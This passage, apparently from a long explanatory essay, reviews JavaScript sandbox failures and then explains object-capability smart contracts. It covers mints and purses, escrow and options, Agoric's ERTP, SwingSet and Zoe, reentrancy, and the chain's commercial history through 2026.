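| Cause | Examples | Could a proof about the core language have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox and the browser read the same text differently | Disguised names, renamed HTML tags, `import` after three dots | No, because the proof begins with correctly parsed code |
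| The language gained new syntax | `import` and asynchronous functions in 2017 | Only if the sandbox also refused all syntax outside the proved language |
| The host tamed an interface badly | Forged wrappers, `google.load` | No, because the wrappers are outside the core language |
| Something belonging to the host leaked | Errors from the host's realm, the real `eval`, top-level variables | Only if the proof also covered the code that runs the guest |
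| A shared object stayed changeable | Caja in 2013, typed arrays in 2022 | Only if someone checked that the real code froze everything the proof required |
| The engine broke the standard | Firefox in 2015 | No |

A core-language proof is better for finding mistakes in the rules themselves. For example, FBJS let every application change the built-in `toString` function, and nobody could have proved its applications isolated without noticing this.

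Checking real library code, as was done for ADsafe, could have caught more of the flaws in Caja and SES. Forged wrappers were a problem in both ADsafe and Caja, and the type checker found the ADsafe case. Such a check might still have missed the stack attack, because formal models of a language often ignore the call stack limit.

### Did the trusted part get smaller?

The developers respond to this record by saying that improvements to the standard let them remove more of their own code, which left less to get wrong. There is good evidence for part of this. Before strict mode, a function could often use the `caller` property to inspect the function that had called it and read that function's arguments, including secrets. Taly and colleagues list this among the holes that strict mode closed. SandboxJS, an unrelated library, still had an escape through the same property in May 2026, according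 to GitLab's *CVE-2026-43898* (2026).

Compartments helped too. After the 2019 escapes, Warner recommended them because they needed much less code than the Realms library. With compartments, the host and its guests share one frozen set of built-ins, so many of the 2019 leaks would have been harmless.

But the smaller design was not always safer. The freezing flaw in 2013 was in the newer, simpler version of Caja. SES failed in 2017 because it relied more on the browser's engine, which kept gaining new language features, and Caja's developers had to bring back the parsing and rewriting they had hoped to avoid. The 2023 breach came after the move to compartments and was as serious as any before it. Removing code from the sandbox made it depend more on the engine, which other people were changing.

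An engine with built-in compartments, such as Moddable's XS, should be less vulnerable to disguised names and missed `import` expressions, because it doesn't need a separate program to predict how it will parse the guest's code. SES still relies on such predictions in ordinary browsers and Node.js.

Taming has not become easier either. A mistake in Caja's substitute for the page led to a Caja advisory. With SES, each host writes its own wrappers, and a mistake in one would not normally appear among SES's advisories. This makes SES's record look better than Caja's even if hosts make the same mistakes.

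## How can money and contracts be built from object references?

The museum's visitor counter is close to a bank account, since it hides a number that other code can change only by calling the functions it has been given. But anyone who holds a reference can copy it, and money must not be copyable. If Alice gives Bob a reference to an object, both of them have it afterwards. Bob won't consider himself paid ten dollars until Alice can no longer spend the same money.

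ERights' *Smart Contracts*, a page on E's website, lists two features that capabilities lack as tradable rights, exclusive transfer and assayability. Assayability lets a third party check what someone is offering. Programs share easily, but exclusivity takes extra work. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) observes that physical property has the opposite problem. An owner who hands over a car no longer has it, and people need legal arrangements such as partnerships to share one.

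In *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000) used object capabilities to build smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and transfer them by rules their parties can inspect. They argued that every new arrangement between people who distrust each other effectively needs a new cryptographic protocol, and that designing one each time is too hard and expensive. Capabilities would spare programmers that work, just as logic gates let engineers design large circuits without working out the analog electronics underneath. A programmer would write the contract in the E language, and E would supply the cryptography.

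### A mint and its purses

The simplest example is a mint, which issues its own currency in objects called purses. The mint illustrates the technique and is not a design for real money. The JavaScript below closely follows the 2013 version. `Nat` returns its argument if it is a non-negative integer that JavaScript can represent exactly, and otherwise throws an error.

```js
function makeMint() {
  const reducers = new WeakMap();
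  const makePurse = () => mint(0);

  function mint(balance) {
    const purse = harden({
      getBalance: () => balance,
      makePurse,
      deposit(amount, source) {
        Nat(balance + amount);
        reducers.get(source)(Nat(amount));
        balance += amount;
      }
    });
    reducers.set(purse, amount => { balance = Nat(balance - amount); });
    return purse;
  }
  return mint;
}
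```

Only code that holds `mint` can create money, so the bank keeps that function to itself. Customers get purses, whose `makePurse` function creates only empty ones. Suppose Alice has 100 dollars, Bob has 200, and Alice buys a poster from Bob for 10:

```js
const mintDollars = makeMint();
const alice = mintDollars(100);
const bob = mintDollars(200);

const payment = alice.makePurse();   // Alice 100, payment  0, Bob 200
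payment.deposit(10, alice);          // Alice  90, payment 10, Bob 200
bob.deposit(10, payment);            // Alice  90, payment  0, Bob 210
```

To pay Bob 10 dollars, Alice gives him a new purse containing that amount. She doesn't give him her main purse because anyone who holds a purse can move all its money elsewhere. Bob can't rely on the new purse yet, because Alice may have kept a reference to it and could empty it just after he checks the balance. He has been paid once the money is successfully deposited from the new purse into his own.

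Before moving any money, `deposit` checks that `source` is a real purse from the same mint. It looks up `source` in `reducers`, a private table that links each of the mint's purses to the function that lowers its balance. A fake purse, or one from another mint, has no entry, so the call fails. Calling a method on `source` would not be a reliable check, since a fake could return any value. Miller calls this use of the table rights amplification, because the purse and the table together give more power than either does alone.

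The original mint used a sealer and an unsealer, a pair of objects that work like an encryption key and a decryption key. *ocap money in scala* (dckc, 2011) translates it into Scala. In that version, a purse returns the function that lowers its balance to any caller, but inside a sealed box that only the mint's own code can open.

`deposit` finishes all its checks before changing either balance, and nothing that could fail runs between the two changes. If the payment purse holds only 5 dollars and Bob tries to deposit 10, `Nat` rejects the result of −5 and both balances stay the same.

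Mistakes are easy to make even in code this short. In Miller's 2010 slides, `deposit` calculates the new balance, takes the money from the source, and then stores the calculated balance. This works for two different purses, but if Alice deposits 10 dollars from her purse of 100 into the same purse, her balance drops to 90 and then becomes 110, which creates 10 dollars. The 2013 version adds the amount after taking the money, so her balance returns to 100. The Scala version mistakenly requires a payment to be less than the purse's full balance, so Alice's payment purse of 10 dollars could never pay Bob 10. The test run that dckc included doesn't reveal this problem because it moves only 50 units out of 1,000.

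The mint also needs frozen built-ins, or another script could replace WeakMap's `get` method and collect the balance-lowering functions.

### What does the mint guarantee?

If the language is secure, the mint has these properties:

- Only a holder of the `mint` function can create money.
- A deposit moves the whole amount or changes nothing.
- Nobody can lower a purse's balance without a reference to that purse.
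- A mint can affect only its own currency.

Alice and Bob still have to trust the bank with their money, because it can issue more dollars or stop answering requests. The bank doesn't have to trust either of them. Alice has to trust Bob to deliver the poster, since he gets the money first. If Alice loses every reference to a purse, she loses whatever is in it.

When the three are on separate computers, Bob's program sends the deposit request to the bank and releases the poster once the promise for the result reports success. The bank's purses also have to survive a crash. Miller and colleagues planned to use Ken for this. Each time a program handles an incoming message, Ken saves the program's objects and outgoing messages before sending anything. Ken also numbers its messages, so a bank that restarts and receives Bob's request again will not deposit the money twice. The version of Ken for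 server-side JavaScript did not yet exist when they published.

`deposit` can change both purses in one uninterrupted step only if they are in the same program. The mint had therefore been an argument that capability languages need ordinary, immediate calls as well as messages. The Spritely Institute's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* answers that argument with a design for a bank that uses only messages.

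### An option to buy seven shares

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a deadline. It is covered if the seller has set the asset aside in advance. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz used a covered call among five mutually suspicious parties as their main example. The version below also has five parties. Alice sells the option, Bob buys it, one issuer issues the stock, another issues the money, and a host runs the contract. To keep the code short, everything runs on one computer. `stock` and `money` are purses that everyone accepts as genuine.

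```js
function writeCall(stock, money, aliceShares, clock, deadline) {
  const escrow = stock.makePurse();
  const proceeds = money.makePurse();
  let open = true;
  escrow.deposit(7, aliceShares);

  return harden({
    option: {
      exercise(payment) {
        if (!open || clock.now() >= deadline) throw new Error('closed');
        proceeds.deposit(10, payment);
        open = false;
        return escrow;
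      }
    },
    writer: {
      proceeds,
      reclaim() {
        if (!open || clock.now() < deadline) throw new Error('unavailable');
        open = false;
        return escrow;
      }
    }
  });
}
```

The host gives `writer` to Alice and `option` to Bob, who has already paid her for it:

| Step | Alice holds | Bob holds | The contract holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | A purse of 7 shares | A purse of 10 dollars | Nothing |
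| The host runs `writeCall` | `writer` and an empty share purse | `option` and his 10 dollars | `escrow` with 7 shares, `proceeds` with nothing |
| Bob exercises the option | `proceeds` with 10 dollars | `escrow` with 7 shares | Two references that it no longer uses |
| Or the deadline passes and Alice reclaims her shares | `escrow` with 7 shares | A useless `option` and his 10 dollars | Two references that it no longer uses |

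Alice has no reference to `escrow` while the option is open, so she can't sell the shares to someone else. The contract creates `proceeds` itself because Alice might otherwise supply a fake purse that rejected every deposit, which would prevent Bob from exercising the option he had paid for.

The copying problem arises when Bob tries to sell the option to Carol, because he can keep a reference to `option`, take her money, and exercise the option before she does. The host could prevent this by using another mint to issue a single unit of a new currency, and requiring that unit from anyone who exercises the option. Carol would deposit the unit in her own purse before paying Bob, and his old references would no longer let him exercise the option.

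Agoric's *Covered Call Contract*, written for the company's contract framework Zoe, also makes the option tradable. Once the seller's asset is in escrow, the contract issues an invitation that the invitation's owner can sell, and a buyer can check what it offers before paying for it.

### Trading when neither side will go first

Suppose Alice wants to trade 10 dollars for 7 of Bob's shares immediately, and neither will hand over anything first. Miller and colleagues wrote an escrow exchange for this in 42 lines of JavaScript. An agent that both sides trust takes the money and the shares, then either swaps them or returns them. The money and the shares have separate issuers, which may be on different computers and hold no references to each other or the agent.

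The core of the contract, lightly simplified, is one decision:

```js
decide(race([
  all([
    transfer(decision, alice.money, bob.money, 10),
    transfer(decision, bob.stock, alice.stock, 7)
  ]),
  failOnly(alice.cancelled),
  failOnly(bob.cancelled)
]));
```

Each call to `transfer` starts by moving one side's assets into an escrow purse and returns a promise for the result. `all` succeeds when both deposits have succeeded and fails as soon as either fails. `race` takes whichever result arrives first and uses it to settle the promise `decision`, which both transfers are waiting for. If the decision is to proceed, each transfer pays the assets in its escrow purse to the other side. Otherwise, each refunds the original owner.

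Promises let the agent's code be written as though the answers were already there, although they may arrive in any order or not at all. The two `cancelled` promises also let a party who is tired of waiting call off the trade, as long as the agent hasn't yet decided. If the agent put Alice's promise directly into the race, she could mark it as successful instead of failed. The race would then succeed before her money was in escrow, and she might get Bob's shares without paying. `failOnly` prevents this by turning any signal from her into a failure.

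The agent also has to get an escrow purse from an unfamiliar money issuer. If it uses Alice's purse to create one, she may supply a fake that accepts deposits without moving any money. If it uses Bob's, he may supply one that steals Alice's money. The agent checks that both purses have the same `makePurse` function, and uses that function only if they do. The mint defines `makePurse` once, outside the purses, to make this check possible. The check establishes that Alice and Bob are using the same currency, but not that the currency has any value.

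The analysis covers cheating by Alice or Bob and assumes that the agent and both issuers are honest. Miller and colleagues note that a full analysis would have to consider every combination.

Bob can also exploit the wait by giving the agent a promise for his share purse and leaving it unresolved while Alice's money sits in escrow. He can then complete the trade if the share price falls or cancel if it rises. This gives him an option he hasn't paid for, and Alice can only cancel first. Agoric's slides on buying a train ticket and a hotel room together raise the same objection to transactions across separate systems, where the last participant to commit gets "an uncompensated option".

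### Who runs the contract?

Many people could use the same escrow exchange, so a company might specialise in running it. But nobody will specialise in running a contract that Alice and Bob have written for themselves, so they need a host that will run any code they agree on. The 2013 design includes such a host.

Bob first sends the host the contract's source code. The host evaluates it in a sandbox whose only endowment is the promise library and gives Bob one token for each role in the contract. Bob sends Alice her token, the source code and the number of her role. She has no reason to believe any of it, because it comes from Bob. If she likes the contract, she sends the host the token along with the code she has read and the role she expects. The host compares them with its own records and refuses if anything differs. Otherwise it uses up the token, keeps her purses until Bob's arrive,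 and then runs the contract.

Alice and Bob therefore have to agree on the issuers, the code, the roles and the host. The host needs no prior knowledge of the contract. But contracts on the same host share a thread, so an endless loop in one would stop all the others.

Miller and colleagues wanted non-experts to write contracts that other non-experts could understand, and they chose JavaScript partly because many people already use it. The host makes sure Alice gets the code she read, but she still has to understand what it does. A non-expert could easily leave out `failOnly`, or miss its absence in a contract Bob wrote.

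### Why can an Agoric payment be spent only once?

The classic purse both stores Alice's savings and carries 10 dollars to Bob. Agoric's token library, ERTP (Electronic Rights Transfer Protocol), separates these two functions. Its name comes from an earlier protocol in E.

| ERTP object | What its holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Mint | Create new units | Whoever runs the currency |
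| Issuer | Create empty purses and check, split or claim payments | Anyone |
| Purse | Store units and withdraw them | Its owner |
| Payment | Deposit or claim its contents, once | The payer, then the payee |

To pay Bob, Alice withdraws 10 dollars from her purse. This creates a payment, which she sends to him as an ordinary argument in a message, and he deposits it in his own purse. A toy version of the two functions might look like this, where all purses of the same currency share the table `live`:

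```js
withdraw(amount) {
  const rest = Nat(balance - Nat(amount));
  const payment = harden({});
  live.set(payment, amount);
  balance = rest;
  return payment;
},
deposit(payment) {
  const total = Nat(balance + live.get(payment));
  live.delete(payment);
  balance = total;
}
```

The payment is an empty object, and its value is an entry in the table. Alice can keep a copy of the reference, but both copies refer to the same entry, and the first deposit deletes that entry. If Alice deposits her copy before Bob does, his deposit fails and he keeps the poster. In Agoric's library too, the payment is no longer valid for any later call.

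Bob can also ask the issuer to exchange the payment for a new one that only he holds. An early example by katelynsills (2019), *Mint and get exclusive payment*, does this with 10 "bucks", and its comments call what Bob receives an "alleged payment" until he has claimed it. Each currency also has a brand, an object that identifies it, but Agoric's *Amounts, Values, and Brands* warns that anyone can make a payment falsely labeled with somebody else's brand. A genuine issuer will reject such a payment, so Bob must get the issuer from a source he trusts.

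An ERTP purse can also give out a deposit facet, a weaker object that accepts payments but can't withdraw money or read the balance. Bob can publish it so that customers can pay him while his program is busy with something else.

### Tokens that know their owners by address

Most tokens on Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in 2015, work differently. A token contract keeps a table of addresses and balances. When someone calls the contract, the network supplies the caller's address, which a digital signature has confirmed if the caller is a person. ERC-20, the standard for interchangeable tokens, has three functions for moving them:

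```js
transfer(to, amount)             // moves the caller's own tokens
approve(spender, amount)         // lets spender take up to this amount
transferFrom(from, to, amount)   // for a spender with approval
```

Alice can use `transfer` to pay a person. But if she uses it to send 10 tokens to a shop's contract, the contract doesn't run and can't detect the payment. Instead, she approves the shop's address to spend 10 of her tokens and then calls the shop's contract, which collects them with `transferFrom`. Many applications request unlimited approval so that customers can skip the approval step next time.

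Suppose Alice has 100 tokens, gives the shop unlimited approval and buys a poster for 10. The shop can still take the other 90, along with any tokens she receives later. If a bug lets an attacker choose the `from` address in the shop's call, the attacker can enter Alice's address and take all her tokens. The token contract allows the transfer because the call comes from the shop, which Alice approved. With ERTP, Alice would have sent the shop a payment of 10, and the same bug would have exposed only that payment.

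A shop with an approval is like the Unix command `cp`, which has to open its files itself, while a shop that receives a payment is like `cat`, whose files are already open when it starts.

Alice could have approved exactly 10 tokens, and newer Ethereum wallets can combine the approval and the purchase in one transaction. But if she lowers an approval from 10 to 5, the shop can spend the 10 just before the change takes effect and then another 5. With ERTP, Alice could still carelessly give the shop her whole purse. However, an ERTP payment starts out limited to one amount, whereas an ERC-20 user has to choose a limit and remember to remove it.

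Accounts have advantages over object references. Anyone can read an ERC-20 token's balances and total supply, but only a purse's holders can see its balance. Alice can look up her approvals and cancel the ones she doesn't want, whereas with references she has to plan for revocation before she hands anything out. A single backed-up key can restore her access to all her tokens, while a program built on purses has to preserve every reference. If the contract allows it, an issuer that must obey a court order can freeze an address in its table without knowing which programs have received money from that address.

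Miller and colleagues compare access lists to collective management of a shared resource, and capabilities to private property. They concede that collective management often works, but expect lists to fail as users and uses multiply. This is an argument by analogy. Ethereum's token market, which relies on lists, has since grown very large. Thefts through old approvals support their concern about excess authority, but not their prediction that lists would not keep up.

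A platform can combine capabilities with accounts. In *managed_coin*, a module for the Aptos blockchain, the rights to create and destroy coins are capabilities, but the module stores them in the account that set up the currency. Karp and Miller (2026) discuss how to classify such designs in *Comparing capability systems*, and Miller separates the model of access control from the technology that implements it. By that reasoning, a blockchain can host purses and payments as well as tables of addresses.

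## How does Agoric's blockchain work, and did developers come to it?

Dean Tribble, Mark Miller, Bill Tulloh and Brian Warner, the founders named on CoinMarketCap's *Agoric price* page, started Agoric in 2018 to run smart contracts in Hardened JavaScript. Miller and Tulloh had already written the 2013 paper on electronic rights with Tom Van Cutsem, and Warner had worked on an early security audit of Ethereum, according to Agoric's account of its origins.

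Agoric bet that a blockchain that ran JavaScript safely could recruit from a much larger group of programmers. Most smart contracts ran on Ethereum, and developers wrote them in Solidity, a language with little use elsewhere. In the company's early years, Tribble argued that about 6,000 people could program in Solidity, while 17 million could program in JavaScript.

### One vat for each contract

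A blockchain is a set of records that many computers maintain jointly. On Agoric, these computers are called validators. Every validator runs every contract, and they must all get the same result to keep agreeing on the records.

Ordinary programs don't always give the same result twice. Suppose the museum's visitor counter stands at 10 when the entrance sends `up` and the exit sends `down`. If `up` arrives first, the entrance gets 11 and the exit gets 10. If `down` arrives first, the exit gets 9 and the entrance gets 10. The final total is the same either way, but the answer each script receives depends on the order, and the script may act differently as a result. Validators therefore have to process messages in the same order.

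Agoric divides programs into vats. Agoric's *JavaScript Framework for Secure Distributed Computing* defines a vat as an event loop with its own message queue, call stack and heap. A vat finishes handling one message before it takes the next. Objects in the same vat can call each other directly, but code has to use Endo's `E` function to send a message to an object in another vat.

Each contract runs in its own vat, and a program called SwingSet carries messages between vats. An early description, *SwingSet Vat*, compares SwingSet to the kernel of an operating system and the vats to the programs that run on it. SwingSet was modeled on KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system of the 1980s. The Spritely Institute notes that the vat comes from the E language.

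SwingSet delivers a message from its queue to a vat, lets the vat finish, then queues any messages the vat has sent. All validators start with the same queue, so they all make the same deliveries in the same order. In *SwingSet nanokernel*, Lemmer Webber (2020) recalled Miller naming this as an advantage of passing all messages through SwingSet. Hardened JavaScript removes other causes of disagreement between validators by preventing contracts from reading the computer's clock or random-number generator.

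Agoric runs contracts on XS, Moddable's engine, because it can count the steps a program takes. This lets SwingSet stop a vat caught in an endless loop after the same number of steps on every validator.

SwingSet also saves each vat's state, so a vat can shut down and resume where it left off. A contract can send a message to another blockchain and carry on when the reply arrives in a later block. Agoric's *Public Comment Request* (2025), a draft plan for the chain's fees and its BLD token, presents this as the basis of what the company now sells as orchestration. An orchestration contract controls accounts on several blockchains and moves money among them over time.

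### Three bricks for five wool

Agoric's Zoe framework deals with the problem of who goes first in a trade, which Sills traced to Thomas Hobbes in *Offer Safety* (2019). The escrow exchange of 2013 solved this problem by holding both sides' assets in the contract, but both sides then depended on the contract's code.

Zoe separates holding the assets from deciding who gets them. It takes the payments into escrow itself, as ERTP payments, and gives the contract only a record of who has put in what. The contract then tells Zoe how to divide the assets. Agoric's *Zoe* (2022) compares this to an online shop that uses a separate payment company and never handles its customers' credit cards. The same page gives the example of a swap of three bricks for five wool, which works like this if Alice has the bricks and Bob has the wool:

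1. Alice starts the swap contract and receives an invitation to take part.
2. She gives Zoe the invitation, a payment of 3 bricks, and a proposal to give 3 bricks for 5 wool. Zoe returns a seat, an object from which she will collect her payout.
3. The contract makes a second invitation, and Alice sends it to Bob.
4. Bob inspects the invitation to confirm which contract code produced it.
5. He makes the matching offer and pays in his 5 wool.
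6. The contract finds that the offers match and asks Zoe to exchange the assets.

Before Zoe carries out the last step, it checks the result against each proposal. A toy version of the check takes a few lines:

```js
const covers = (holding, list) =>
  Object.keys(list).every(kind => holding[kind] >= list[kind]);

const isOfferSafe = (proposal, holding) =>
  covers(holding, proposal.want) || covers(holding, proposal.give);
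```

Each person must end up with everything they asked for or everything they put in. Agoric calls this guarantee offer safety. Zoe also checks that the contract has not created or destroyed any assets. Now suppose that the swap contract has a bug or a dishonest author:

| What the contract asks for | Alice gets | Bob gets | The contract keeps | Zoe's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed swap | 5 wool | 3 bricks | Nothing | Accepts |
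| A refund | 3 bricks | 5 wool | Nothing | Accepts |
| A hidden fee | 4 wool | 3 bricks | 1 wool | Refuses, because Alice has neither 5 wool nor 3 bricks |
| Plain theft | Nothing | Nothing | 3 bricks and 5 wool | Refuses |
| A counting error | 6 wool | 3 bricks | Nothing | Refuses, because only 5 wool are in escrow |

When Zoe refuses, the assets stay where they were, and Alice can leave with her 3 bricks. If the contract does nothing, she can normally withdraw the offer. She does not need to read the contract's code to know that she will not lose both the bricks and the wool.

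### What can still go wrong with a safe offer?

The guarantee covers only what Alice wrote in her proposal. Suppose she will accept 5 wool for her 3 bricks, and Bob will give up to 8 wool for 1 brick. The contract can give Alice 5 wool, give Bob 1 brick, and keep 2 bricks and 3 wool for its author, and both proposals still pass the check. Similarly, if a bidder offers up to 100 dollars for a painting and the auction's rules set the price at 60, a faulty contract can still take the full 100.

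Zoe compares quantities and does not check prices. If the wool's issuer makes a million more units tomorrow, Alice's 5 wool may be worthless, even though she received the quantity she asked for. A gift has no protection, because its list of wanted items is empty and any result satisfies it.

Loans show two further limits. Inter Protocol, for years the main application on Agoric, issued IST, a stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar. A borrower locked other tokens in an account called a vault and received new IST. Suppose someone locks tokens worth 600 dollars and borrows 200 IST. They proposed to give the tokens and get 200 IST, so Zoe's role ends once the IST arrives.

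What happens to the 600 dollars in tokens then depends on an oracle and a committee. The oracle, a service that feeds outside information to a contract, reports the tokens' price. The committee sets the minimum ratio of collateral to debt. This borrower's ratio is 300 percent. If the oracle wrongly reports that the tokens have halved in value, or the committee raises the minimum to 350 percent, the contract sells the collateral. Inter Protocol's borrowers faced such an increase in 2025, when the system's managers planned to raise the minimum every week until no vault could meet it.

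### The theft that messages prevent

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from it, then worth around 50 million dollars. The flaw was in the order of two steps. In JavaScript it would look like this:

```js
withdraw(customer) {
  const owed = balances.get(customer);
  customer.receive(owed);        // runs the customer's code now
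  balances.set(customer, 0);
}
```

On Ethereum, paying a contract can run code in that contract before the payer's code has finished. Consider a fund whose `withdraw` function pays out a user's balance before setting it to zero. An attacker with a balance of 10 can write a `receive` function that calls `withdraw` again, and the fund pays another 10. Five nested calls take 50, of which 40 belongs to other people. This is called a reentrancy attack because the attacker re-enters the function while it is still running.

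On Agoric the customer's contract is in another vat, so the fund cannot call it directly. It has to send a message:

```js
withdraw(customer) {
  const owed = balances.get(customer);
  E(customer).receive(owed);     // runs the customer's code later
  balances.set(customer, 0);
}
```

The message waits until `withdraw` has finished, and by then the balance is zero. The programmer made the same mistake in both versions, but it loses money only in the first. In its description of the platform, Agoric gives hazards like reentrancy as one reason for dividing programs into vats.

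A single word can bring the problem back:

```js
async withdraw(customer) {
  const owed = balances.get(customer);
  await E(customer).receive(owed);
  balances.set(customer, 0);
}
```

With `await`, the function stops until the customer replies, and the vat handles other messages in the meantime. The attacker can delay the reply and send more withdrawal requests, and the balance will still be 10 when the vat handles each one. Vats prevent the nested call that emptied The DAO, but a programmer still has to check what might change during each `await`. These dangerous places are visible in the code, whereas in Solidity any call to another contract may be dangerous.

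Even without `await`, a failed payment leaves the customer's balance at zero, so the contract has to detect the failure and restore the balance. Ethereum does this automatically within a transaction. A program can borrow money, trade on two exchanges and repay the loan, and if the last step fails, the network undoes everything. On Agoric, those steps run in separate vats at different times, so the programmer must write code to reverse the earlier ones. Zoe can move assets among all the participants in one contract in a single step, but not across several contracts.

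Steps that run at different times can also run in the wrong order, as happened to QSTN, one of the few outside teams on the chain. QSTN, which pays people in tokens for answering surveys, won approval for its contracts in December 2025. The deployment included an update to the chain's information about other blockchains, and the contract needed that information. Agoric's system ran the two steps at the same time, so the contract started too early and the deployment failed. QSTN had to ask the token holders to vote again on a proposal with only the contract.

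Agoric's own engineers had a similar problem in July 2025 with the first version of Ymax, a new investment product. The installation code needed the object that represents the issuer of USDC, a dollar-backed token, but nobody had connected that object to the place where the code looked for it (Agoric, 2025). The installation stalled until a second vote added the connection.

Charging fees also becomes harder. On most blockchains, the user pays in advance for the computing a transaction needs. A contract that works for weeks has no single user to charge, especially if one of its actions serves many customers at once. Under Agoric's 2025 plan, users pay a small "postage" fee for each message, and contracts pay for everything else from their own accounts. If a contract's account runs out, its messages to other chains pause, perhaps partway through a job.

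### The end of the stablecoin

Agoric had two tokens, BLD and IST. BLD holders secured the chain by locking up their tokens, and they voted on its rules. IST was meant for fees and everyday payments. In spring 2025 the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation (DCF), which works with Agoric, proposed closing Inter Protocol and IST with it.

DCF's *The Future of Inter Protocol* cited rising costs and weak demand for decentralized stablecoins. A reply in the discussion added that the protocol took up too much of Agoric's staff time. Some users objected that people who had borrowed IST to buy other tokens would have to repay it while prices were low.

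The complaints are different in the longer thread on DCF's *Sunset Inter Protocol and Begin Wind-Down Process*. One person used IST to turn real estate into tokens and wanted to keep a decentralized dollar. Another had closed his vaults because he could use only two volatile tokens, ATOM and OSMO, as collateral, and said the team had never tried to make the system useful. He was told that a February discussion had asked users which assets to add next, and nobody had commented.

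DCF's *#93 Signaling Proposal for the Strategic Sunsetting of Inter Protocol* (2025) was put to a vote from 28 April to 1 May. It passed with 75.75 percent in favour and a turnout of 51.69 percent. Nearly all the other votes were abstentions. Under the plan, nobody could open a new vault after the vote, and the minimum collateral would rise each week from the end of May. Every vault was to close by 30 June. Agoric says IST ended in July 2025.

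DefiLlama's *Agoric* page, which tracks the money in the chain's financial applications, showed only 1.35 million dollars in May 2025, after the wind-down had begun. Inter Protocol held 1.34 million of that, so the other applications held almost nothing. By December, DefiLlama's *CDP Protocols on Agoric* showed 117,835 dollars remaining in lending systems of this type.

### "Overly optimistic"

Tribble, Agoric's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 open letter to the Agoric community that he had cut staff and changed the strategy, and he took responsibility for both. He wrote that the original plan to recruit JavaScript developers had "proved overly optimistic within the shifting market context of 2022". Orchestration had attracted interest, but he considered waiting for other companies to build on it "too long and indirect". Agoric would build its own product, and the cuts had left it with enough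 money for more than two years.

In the forum thread *#97 Proposal to Switch Agoric Gas Token to BLD from IST*, one user warned that the plan would fail if the company again expected developers to just come and build, and asked for permissionless contracts. A team member replied that they were "very much not expecting developers to come and build on Agoric at this time".

As the user's request suggests, the comparison of 6,000 with 17 million leaves out how contracts get installed. Anyone who pays the fee can install a contract on Ethereum within minutes, but a contract on Agoric's main chain needed the approval of BLD holders. Getting that approval could take a lot of work, even for QSTN, a company that had received a grant from Agoric. QSTN tested its contracts on several trial networks, simulated heavy use, checked that they would survive a restart, added a way to pause them, and went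 through a security review. It then had to find voters, and it appealed for more when turnout stood at 33.25 percent, just under the required 33.40. The proposal passed with a turnout of 40.10 percent, but the deployment failed (QSTN, 2025).

Agoric found the procedure too slow for its own work. After three votes on early versions of Ymax, it asked BLD holders to let it update the test contract without a vote, so that it could respond quickly to users. That change had a side effect that took another vote to fix.

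The forum's list of discussions, a rough guide to new applications, shows contracts for three between May 2025 and May 2026. Fast USDC, which Agoric built with the companies Circle and Noble, moves USDC between blockchains in about a minute. Ymax is Agoric's own, and only QSTN's contract came from an outside developer. According to CoinMarketCap, Noble, Osmosis and other blockchain teams had also begun to connect their systems to Agoric's orchestration, but this falls far short of attracting a sizable share of 17 million programmers.

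### Ymax and the chain in 2026

Ymax spreads a customer's USDC across interest-paying services, such as the lending service Aave, on several blockchains, and moves the money when rates are better elsewhere. The customer signs once for a series of steps that would otherwise each need a signature. Mihailescu (2025), in *The Agoric Road Ahead*, called Ymax the first major application of a "product-led phase". A private test began in November 2025, and a wider one followed in 2026.

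Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (August 2026) reported that customers had placed more than $16 million through Ymax, and named three investment firms that had each put in at least $1 million. One of the firms behind the total was already an investor in Agoric, so its deposit is weaker evidence of outside demand. Still, $16 million is about twelve times what the whole chain held in May 2025.

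It does not yet produce much income. Agoric's fee plan estimates that a deposit to Aave costs less than a cent to run on Agoric and about 18 cents on the other blockchain, and suggests a 10 percent commission on such costs. At that rate, a million deposits would bring in about $18,000.

The chain is still running, and its engineers still maintain it. Polkachu's *Prop 119* (2026) records an upgrade planned for 27 July 2026, mainly to bring in a new version of Cosmos, the toolkit the chain is built on. The chain attracts little public attention. The upgrade's announcement had 49 views on the forum when the thread about closing Inter Protocol had 1,173. In August 2026, The Block's *Agoric (BLD) USD Price* (2026) page showed $670 worth of BLD traded in a day. By late 2026, all the BLD in circulation was worth $2.85 million, and the price was 99.46 percent below its August 2022 peak.

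### Has anyone robbed it?

No theft through a flaw in Zoe, SwingSet or a contract on the Agoric chain appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that the design is secure, because a thief with the skill to break a new kind of contract had more lucrative targets. In May 2025, all of Agoric's financial applications together held less than a thirtieth of what the DAO's attacker took. The approval procedure also kept out careless and hostile contracts, so Zoe has seldom been tested against the kind of code it was designed to protect users from.

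More is at risk with Ymax, but it relies less on Zoe. Agoric says customers keep custody of their money and authorize every action. But the Ymax contract coordinates accounts on other blockchains, and Zoe can refund only what it holds in escrow on Agoric's blockchain. Once a customer's USDC is in Aave, its safety depends on the Ymax code, the services that carry messages between the chains, and Aave itself.

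### Two languages with other histories

Move and Cadence are also contract languages with capability-like designs, and programmers had to learn both from scratch. Each lets a programmer declare a token to be a resource, which code cannot copy or lose. ERTP protects payments similarly, but with a private table rather than a language rule. Facebook's engineers created Move for Libra, a digital currency the company announced in 2019 and gave up in 2022. Former Facebook employees then used Move for two new blockchains, Aptos and Sui, whose financial applications attracted hundreds of millions of dollars. Dapper Labs made Cadence for its blockchain Flow, which launched in 2020. In Cadence, an account's owner can issue a capability, which is a limited link to an object in the account, and later revoke it. Flow had one great success, the basketball collectibles of NBA Top Shot, but the craze faded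 after 2021. Neither language prevents ordinary mistakes. In May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange on Sui, to take more than 200 million dollars.

### Why did so few developers come?

In his letter, Tribble partly blames the market. BLD peaked in August 2022, when prices across the industry were already falling, and TerraUSD, a stablecoin on another Cosmos blockchain, had collapsed that May. The downturn helps explain the weak demand for IST. It explains the lack of developers less well, because Aptos opened in October 2022 and Sui in May 2023, in the same bad market. However, they had much more money to spend, since the companies behind them had each raised over 300 million dollars from investors.

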